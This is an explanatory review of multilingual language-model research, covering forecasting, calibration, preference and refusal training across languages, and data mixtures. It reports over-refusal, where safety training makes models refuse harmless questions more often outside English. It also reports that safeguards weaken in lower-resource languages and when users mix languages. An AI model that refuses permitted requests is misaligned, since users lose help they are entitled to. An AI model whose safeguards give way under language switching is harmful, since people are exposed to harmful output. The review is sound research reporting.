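In 2023, a large general model was often not the most accurate choice outside English. Ahuja and other members of the team had compared large and small models in *MEGA* (2023), and the slides report that models fine-tuned for a task mostly beat large models that only received a prompt. Even small fine-tuned models such as mBERT and mT5 outperformed GPT-3.5, and in some cases GPT-4, though GPT-4 did better on commonsense reasoning. Both sides may have had an advantage, because the small models had trained on many examples of the task, while GPT-4 might have seen some of the test questions during its own training.

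The slides also advised developers using models trained mainly on English to translate queries from low-resource languages into English first. This usually gave the best results, but the score then measures the translator and the model together, not how well the model handles the original language.

Large models have improved a great deal since then, as the rise in OpenAI's Amharic scores showed, but the old finding still holds in some cases. In *Ibom NLP* (2025), a study of minority languages in Nigeria, a fine-tuned model built for African languages identified the topic of a text better than any large model prompted without examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, matching models fine-tuned on more than 700 examples. Large models can also supply training data for smaller ones. In one set of experiments in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), small models that used examples written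 by a large model outperformed that large model in 14 of 18 cases.

These results concern sorting texts into categories, a task that suits small specialised models. They do not show that mBERT can match a modern assistant at writing or answering open-ended questions. But large models still had much room for improvement in the least-resourced languages in December 2025, when *IndicParam* (2025) reported that the best model averaged 59.2% across eight Indian test sets. All three studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better in these languages.

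### Forecasting a score without a test

Ahuja's slides showed question marks in place of mBERT's accuracy in Indonesian, Gujarati, Hausa and Korean, because the task had no labelled test set in those languages. The proposed remedy was to predict the missing scores by regression. Researchers record the model's score in each language that has a test set, fit a formula that relates the scores to known features of the languages, and apply it to a language without one.

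Ahuja and colleagues forecast a model's score in a language from the amount of training text in that language, the quality of the tokenizer, and several measures of similarity to English. These measures included shared word pieces, grammar, sounds, ancestry and geographic distance. A regression needs many data points, but seven of their 11 tasks had scores in ten languages or fewer. They therefore fitted all the tasks jointly, so that patterns found in a task with 48 languages could improve the forecast for a task with only seven.

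To test the forecasts, they hid one language at a time, predicted its score and measured the error. The errors below are for XLM-R, in percentage points.

| Forecasting method | All 11 tasks | Tasks with at most 10 languages | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the other languages | 6.89 | 5.53 | 3.07 |
| Best method fitted to one task at a time | 5.51 | 5.03 | 1.97 |
| Best method fitted to all tasks jointly | 4.98 | 4.02 | 3.54 |

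The joint method helps most where data are scarce, as intended. But overall it improves on a plain average by less than two points, and on XNLI it does worse. Its errors are also much larger on some tasks, at 9.15 points for named entities.

The figure of 4.98 is also too optimistic for the languages that most need forecasts. Ahuja and colleagues hid a language's score on one task but kept its scores on the others, so the figure applies to a new task in a language that already has some tests. The error of 5.51 is the better guide for a language with no tests, but even that was measured on languages with enough resources to appear in a benchmark.

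A harder trial fitted the formula only to languages in classes 4 and 5 and forecast scores for those in class 3 and below. For XLM-R, two methods fitted to one task at a time, including the one in the table, did worse than the plain average. The joint methods did better, but they again used scores from other tasks. Ahuja and colleagues warn that forecasts become less accurate when a language's features lie far from those in the data. The database they used also lacks information on grammar and sounds for most languages. Geographic distance is available for all of them, which may partly explain why it looked like the most important measure of similarity.

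Choudhury and others had put forecasts of this kind into a tool, which Srinivasan, Kholkar and colleagues (2022) describe in *LITMUS Predictor* as making "reliable performance projections" and helping developers decide which languages to label data in. The second use is safer because the newly labelled data will reveal a wrong forecast, whereas if a developer launches a service in Hausa on the strength of a forecast alone, users will be the first to discover the error. A forecast with an error of about five points also cannot settle a close choice between models, such as one under the maximin rule that depends on a tenth of a point.

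### Calibration

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and the highest probability is its confidence. The classifier is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Calibration matters when someone acts on the confidence. For example, a platform might suspend an account only when a hate-speech detector is at least 95% confident. If the detector is overconfident in Swahili, that rule will wrongly suspend more Swahili speakers than the platform expects.

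To measure the expected calibration error, researchers sort *n* answers into groups *B<sub>m</sub>* by confidence, compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence, and weight the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%). It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and both gaps add to the error.

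In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on English examples of four tasks and measured their calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in English and other languages. On XNLI, XLM-R's error was 7.32 points in English, 13.34 on average in the other 14 languages and 19.07 in Swahili. The average error was higher outside English for both models on all four tasks, although the difference was only a tenth of a point for mBERT on a test of commonsense reasoning. XLM-R's error on XNLI was larger in languages that had less training text, grammar less like that of English and fewer word pieces shared with English. The model's confidence therefore tends to be less reliable in the languages where it makes more mistakes.

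They tried two standard remedies. Temperature scaling works after training. The model computes a raw score *o<sub>k</sub>* for each label *k*, and the method divides all of these by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(o_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j/T)}$$

With three labels and raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, the top label gets a probability of 79% when *T* is 1 and 58% when *T* is 2. Changing *T* doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples. Label smoothing works during training. It lowers the target for the correct label from 100% to 90% and divides the remaining 10% among the wrong labels, which discourages extreme confidence.

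| XLM-R on XNLI | English | Average elsewhere | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.32 | 13.34 | 19.07 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.02 | 6.74 | 11.81 |
| Label smoothing | 3.20 | 6.93 | 12.10 |
| Both, using English data only | 4.10 | 4.89 | 9.35 |
| Both, with *T* chosen separately for each language | 4.10 | 4.05 | 4.64 |

Combining the two methods cut the average calibration error by almost two thirds using only English data, and accuracy hardly changed. Adding examples in each language improved the average only slightly more but halved the error in the worst language. The difference was larger for mBERT, whose error in Thai started at 45.15 points and was still 30.51 after both methods were applied with English data alone. Further training on Thai examples reduced it to about 4. English data can therefore fix calibration for most languages in a test while leaving the confidence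 scores for one of them very unreliable.

Combining the two methods does not always work best. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, temperature scaling alone reduced XLM-R's average error from 4.28 to 2.29, while using both raised it to 4.44. Swahili was the lowest-resource language in the study, so the results provide no direct evidence about most of the hundred or so languages these models support.

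### Do newer models have the same problem?

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of open models on multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages. LLaMA3's calibration error was 4.6 points in English and averaged 23.1 in the other languages. Qwen3, which had trained on text in 119 languages, had an error of 12.1 in English and 13.7 elsewhere. A smaller gap did not always mean better confidence scores, since Olmo3's error was large both in English (28.7) and elsewhere (27.2).

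Ahuja's slides described multilingual models as often overconfident, but LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English, which makes the earlier remedy less useful. When Zhou and colleagues fitted one temperature to all languages, LLaMA3's average error rose from 22.4 to 23.4. They reduced it to 6.0 by taking the confidence from earlier stages of the model's computation, chosen separately for each language. However, this method requires labelled examples in every language, so it is limited by the same shortage of tests.

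Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two much stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to state their confidence as a percentage before and after answering. The questions included 750 trivia items, both in English and machine-translated into Marathi. Three native speakers also wrote 201 questions about local events from Marathi news reports. The table gives the calibration errors in percentage points.

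| Model and timing | English trivia | Translated trivia | Local questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 19.5 | 20.5 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 19.4 | 18.9 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 7.1 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 7.7 | 12.2 | 25.5 |

Translation made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. Claude's error rose by more than half but remained lower than GPT-5.4's. The changes on translated mathematics and logic problems were also mostly small. Both models did much worse on the local questions, and their confidence became a poor guide to which answers were right. After answering, GPT-5.4 was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

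The two Marathi sets differ in more than locality, so Kale does not conclude that the problem has moved from language to local knowledge. The local questions may be harder, and human judges marked them with partial credit, while the trivia had fixed reference answers. Asking the models the same 201 questions in English would help separate the effect of the language from that of the subject matter. Even without that comparison, the result supports the tutorial's warning about translated tests. A developer who had only the translated trivia would have judged both models to be, at worst, a few points less well calibrated in Marathi than in English.

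Poor calibration can also affect which users get the better model. To save money, some services let a small model answer first and pass on the questions it is least confident about to a larger one. Hossen and colleagues simulated this with small open models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and found that the share of questions passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. More questions should be passed on in languages where the small model makes more mistakes, so unequal shares can be fair if low confidence identifies those mistakes. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, however, low confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying the mistakes that the larger model would correct. Passing on the same share of questions in every language removed the disparity with little loss of overall accuracy.

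### What calibration leaves out

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA3 was best calibrated in English and second best in Yoruba, where its calibration error was 8.2 points. Its accuracy in Yoruba was 27.4% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. The model's low confidence was appropriate, but its answers would still have been useless to a Yoruba speaker.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without depending on the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a score that reflected only the difficulty of the question. It gave a right and a wrong answer to the same question equal confidence, yet its calibration error was about one point. They then tested ten real methods of estimating confidence on 11 language models. Most methods gave stable scores when the wording of a prompt or answer changed, but were poor at distinguishing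 answers with different meanings, which users need in order to know whether a particular answer is right.

Reliability also includes consistent behaviour, which Ahuja covered through CheckList, a method for testing specific abilities. Some tests use simple cases that any usable system should get right. Others make a change that should not affect the result, such as replacing one person's name with another, or a change with a predictable effect, such as adding a complaint to a favourable review. Choudhury and others translated English checklists into more languages. The slides report the worst results in languages with little or no training text, including Gujarati, Hausa, Quechua and Yoruba, and in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Thai and Hebrew. These tests can locate faults that are not visible in an average score, but translating them raises the same grammatical problems as translating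 bias tests.

People respond to wording as well as to numbers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o answer exam questions with phrases like "I think" or "I am 100% sure". When it used strong wording, it was wrong 11.3% of the time in English and 14.9% in Japanese. In a separate experiment, bilingual participants saw the opening of an answer to a trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Multiplying the two rates gives a risk of relying on a wrong answer of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese.

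These products are rough because the two rates come from different questions, and they apply only to strongly worded answers. GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers, which should reduce the danger. But participants also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so equally cautious wording protected Japanese readers less.

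## The open questions the tutorial named, and the evidence since

The tutorial's two closing slides list thirteen open questions. Patra and colleagues don't credit any question to an individual, so all thirteen belong to the whole team. Several are about training: how post-training in English affects a model's other languages, which mixture of languages to train on, and how little text is enough. Others are about how to test socio-cultural knowledge, whether one universal model is better than several small ones, and what to do for languages with hardly any text.

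### English preferences in other languages

One open question in the slides is "RLHF/fine-tuning in English". In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

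Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used the newer method in the closest available test of the team's question. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models that no longer reliably refused harmful requests. To teach the models to refuse again, they used pairs of answers in which the refusal was always preferred, and varied which of 12 European languages the pairs were in. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer, averaged over six higher-resource languages (including English) and six lower-resource ones.

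| Training pairs | Number | 8B, higher | 8B, lower | 70B, higher | 70B, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English pairs alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, so refusals do transfer. The larger model still gave harmful answers to 9.1% of requests in the lower-resource languages, compared with 0.05% in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is insufficient, but their smaller model did better in the lower-resource languages with English pairs than with pairs in all twelve languages.

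The comparison is also flawed because the twelve-language set is twelve times as large as the English one. Quantity is probably not the whole explanation, though, since the set for the six higher-resource languages is six times as large as the English one and still left the 70B model at 5.2% in the languages it omitted. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of pairs fixed and include languages with fewer resources. The "lower-resource" group here consists of languages such as Polish and Czech, which have far more resources than Hausa or Gondi.

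Two other studies suggest why transfer weakens, though their findings are correlations and do not prove the cause. *MPO* (2025) used translated pairs of safe and unsafe answers to measure how strongly three models favoured the safe one. The preference was weaker in lower-resource languages, and a weaker preference went with more harmful answers. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined how models represent harmful prompts internally. Translated and culturally adapted prompts in the same language had similar internal representations, but both were only weakly connected to what the model had learned from English safety training.

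Reward models seem to transfer better across languages. *CroCo* (2026) cites evidence that reward models trained on English work robustly in other languages, while calling preference training outside English "comparatively underexplored". Recognising a good answer in another language may be easier for a model than writing one. If so, developers could use an English-trained reward model to choose between answers in a language that has no human comparisons. But they would still be applying preferences collected from English speakers, which is what Choudhury objected to.

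Refusing a harmful request is also an unusually simple preference, since the right answer is much the same everywhere. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications and reported that training against toxic and biased output transfers across languages better than training to refuse. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues in which English debiasing and detoxification transferred partially to other languages, but often made the text in those languages worse. The tutorial's unqualified statement that bias mitigation does not transfer was therefore too pessimistic, although transfer still needs to be checked.

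### Safeguards in released models

Companies rarely disclose which languages their safety training used, so tests of released models can measure the safety gap between languages but not identify its cause. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which government AI safety institutes from several countries ran on two open models in ten languages. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. The test used one run per language and few human annotators, so small differences between languages mean little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites this test as one sign that safety training can degrade outside English.

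Safety training can also make a model less helpful, for example by making it refuse harmless questions that sound alarming. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with versions whose safety training had been largely undone. In most of the models, safety training reduced helpfulness more in the five other languages tested than in English.

A controlled check in the same paper gave the opposite result. Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the same multilingual instructions, then gave one English safety examples and the other an equal number of ordinary instructions. The safety examples reduced helpfulness most in English. A released model from the same family showed a similar pattern, so the paper's main finding does not always hold. The check fits the refusal results for the 70B model, which gave the fewest harmful answers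 in English after training on English pairs alone. The 8B model did slightly better in Spanish and Portuguese than in English.

Later evidence partly answers the team's question about English preferences. Refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, but unevenly, and the extent varies by model. It is still unclear whether preferences about tone, family or religion also carry over, because a test with one correct answer for all languages cannot measure this.

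### Training models to reason

The slides also asked how post-training affects a model's command of many languages. In 2023 the evidence came from instruction training, which seemed to help in both English and other languages, with some trade-off when the prompts were multilingual. Much post-training now rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) applied this method to nine small open models. They trained a separate copy of each model in each of 11 languages, plus one copy on all 11 together, using the same number of training steps each time. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training.

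| Training language | Tested in English | French | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| The tested language | 25.9 | 25.6 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 32.2 |
| All 11 languages | 23.8 | 23.2 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

Training in English produced 85% of the possible gain in French but only 54% in Swahili. For other languages, training in a language other than English often worked better. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a model trained in German scored 63.3% on a Bengali test, while one trained in English scored 47.5%.

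These experiments rewarded models for reasoning in English even when the question was in another language. Rewarding them for reasoning in the language of the question lowered scores by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, and by more in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. That loss may be acceptable if users need to read and check the reasoning.

Average gains can hide large losses. Three of the nine models got much worse at tasks with English content after training in Swahili or Telugu, and several got worse at hard mathematics when the training contained no English. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not tune the method for each language, so better settings might avoid some of these losses. For small models and checkable puzzles, which do not involve values or preferences, the question now has a fairly good answer: most of the benefit transfers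 across languages, the poorest languages gain far more from their own data, and developers must test languages they did not train on.

### Testing cultural knowledge and reasoning

The team wanted datasets for "socio-cultural knowledge/reasoning", but knowledge and reasoning need different tests. Explaining the difference between the Hindi pronouns *aap* and *tum* takes cultural knowledge, while choosing which to use for a boss who is also a younger cousin takes reasoning. Two Hindi speakers may disagree about that choice.

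There are now good examples to follow for testing knowledge. Kale's locally written Marathi questions exposed weaknesses that translated trivia had missed. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark* similarly tests safety with material grounded in Taiwanese language and culture instead of a translation. It argues that a model needs cultural knowledge from its main training to detect local harms, and that later training on translated examples is not enough.

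Vij and colleagues reached a similar view of translation while running their test. Literal translations were insufficient, and some prompts kept English names or referred to Japanese media figures whom speakers of other languages might not know. They recommend adapting prompts to each culture, although they admit that this makes results harder to compare across languages. Developers therefore probably need both a test adapted to each culture and one designed for comparing languages.

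Annotators in the joint test also noted that direct refusals tend to be avoided in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi because they would seem impolite. Marking responses by whether they contain a blunt "no" could therefore misclassify a polite refusal in Japanese or reward a rude one.

Coverage is the larger problem. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked claims of multilingual coverage one language at a time and found that many did not hold up. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in the African languages they studied. Yong and colleagues, who found that researchers rarely study a language other than English on its own, favour reporting the worst result across languages as well as the average. The maximin rule is easier to defend for safety than for accuracy, since good behaviour in one language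 does not make up for a dangerous failure in another.

Researchers have partly answered the question. They know how to write a local test of knowledge, but most languages lack one. A test of cultural reasoning needs a way to score answers that members of the culture disagree about.

### Which languages to mix, and how much text

The 2023 slides described two ways to divide a training budget among languages. In temperature sampling, a language with *n<sub>j</sub>* examples gets the share

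$$P(j) = \frac{n_j^{\alpha}}{\sum_k n_k^{\alpha}}$$

When α is 1, shares are proportional to the amount of text, and a smaller α gives languages with less text a larger share. If one language has 10,000 documents and another has 100, the second gets 1% of the training when α is 1 and 9% when α is 0.5. The other method, UniMax, starts with the language that has the least text and keeps the shares as equal as possible. According to the slides, UniMax works better. Neither method lets a developer measure the downside of adding a language.

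Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated that cost from 774 training runs covering more than 400 languages. They measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and fitted this formula:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the size of the model and *D* the amount of text per language. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data, and this α is unrelated to the one above. The positive exponent means that adding languages requires a larger model, because they share its limited capacity. The negative exponent means that each language needs slightly less text of its own as others are added, because training on one language also improves the model's performance on others.

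To serve four times as many languages without losing quality, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. This takes about 3.8 times the computing power (1.4 × 2.74), compared with 4 times for four separate models of the original size, each serving a quarter of the languages. Sharing one model therefore saves almost no computation, but it cuts the text needed per language by about 32%, which matters far more for languages with little text.

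It also matters which languages are trained together. Longpre and colleagues estimated how training on one language affects another for 1,444 ordered pairs, measuring 80 directly and inferring the rest. On their scale, zero means the second language neither helps nor hurts. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so a shared script reduces interference but doesn't, on average, remove it. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But help was often one-sided, so a developer can't assume that two languages benefit each other equally.

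This is a strong partial answer to the question about mixtures, but it offers much less evidence on how little text is enough. The cost formula assumes that developers never have to repeat text, but the models for Hindi and Swahili already showed diminishing returns from repetition. Many languages have far less text than those two. According to the tutorial's slides, 57 languages each made up less than 0.001% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

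A developer with little text in a language can extend an existing model instead of training a new one. *Data and Model Centric Approaches for Expansion of Large Language Models*, a 2025 tutorial by Kunchukuttan, Dabre and colleagues, reported that continued training reaches the same loss with 25–50% less computation than training from scratch. Keeping some English in the training data is important. In one experiment the tutorial cites, a model's score on English knowledge tasks fell from 79.3 to 44.2 after further training without English. Continued training can also make a model seem better in the new language than it is, because the model gets better at predicting text without getting better at tasks.

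They also report that a model can adapt to new word pieces with a training text of fewer than a billion pieces. That is small by industry standards, but many languages still don't have that much text. It therefore remains an open question how little text is enough when no related language or script is available.

### One universal model or several smaller ones

Longpre and colleagues' experiments also help with the choice between universal and specialised models. They took a 2-billion-parameter multilingual model, trained it further on one language at a time, and compared the results with new models trained only on that language. The further-trained models were better at first, but the new ones overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. That point would change with a better or worse multilingual model, and they could not explain why it differed between languages.

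Most languages have too little text to reach the crossing point. FineWeb2, a collection of web text that Kunchukuttan and colleagues recommend, has about three trillion words in more than 1,000 languages. That averages at most three billion words per language, and the large languages have much more than the average. A team working on a small language should therefore specialise a multilingual model, while a team working on a language with as much text as French could reasonably train a monolingual model instead.

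Lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model, so comparisons on actual tasks matter too. Kunchukuttan and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison in which models trained on a pair of languages beat a single model trained on many on all four tests, but by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Similarly, a model built for African languages came out ahead in the Nigerian study of topic classification.

These margins are too small, and the tasks too narrow, to settle the matter for a modern assistant that people use for everything from homework to medical questions. The question is partly answered. Specialising helps with a defined task, or where text is plentiful, but the specialised model for a small language will usually be a universal model with further training. It will keep whatever preferences the universal model learned in English unless its makers retrain those too.

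### Languages with little or no text

The remaining questions concern languages for which web text will never be the main resource. The team asked whether models could use linguistic knowledge to handle a new language with very little data. For many small languages, the best material is a grammar written by a linguist, perhaps with a word list. A researcher can put the grammar in a model's prompt and ask for translations of new sentences. But grammars are full of translated examples, and a model might imitate those without using the explanations, so a convincing test has to compare translations made with the whole grammar to translations made with the examples alone.

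Another question was whether models can reason about language itself, which is called "meta-linguistic reasoning". Linguistics olympiads are a natural test. Contestants get a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and have to work out the rules and apply them. Published problems may be in the training data, so a researcher would need new problems, or old ones respelled to make the language unrecognisable. The reasoning gains that Dobler and colleagues measured are not evidence of this ability, because a model can solve a logic puzzle in Swahili without being able to work out how Swahili grammar works.

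Unwritten languages pose a different problem for speech models, because ordinary speech recognition turns sound into text. A model for such a language has to answer in speech or translate directly into a written language. Kunchukuttan and colleagues suggest audio and scanned documents as extra sources of training text, which helps languages that people write but seldom publish online. The advice to look for partner languages with the same script doesn't apply to unwritten languages.

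None of the training studies above settles these three questions, because they all relied on existing written text. Where such text is scarce, even collecting data takes a different approach. Bali's part of the slides describes gathering Gondi data through WhatsApp, which people already used, and Idu Mishmi data offline.

The slides also list external tools, endangered languages, models that handle images or sound, and the mixing of languages in everyday speech. Language mixing already matters for safety. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review which found that safeguards "weaken sharply" when users mix languages.
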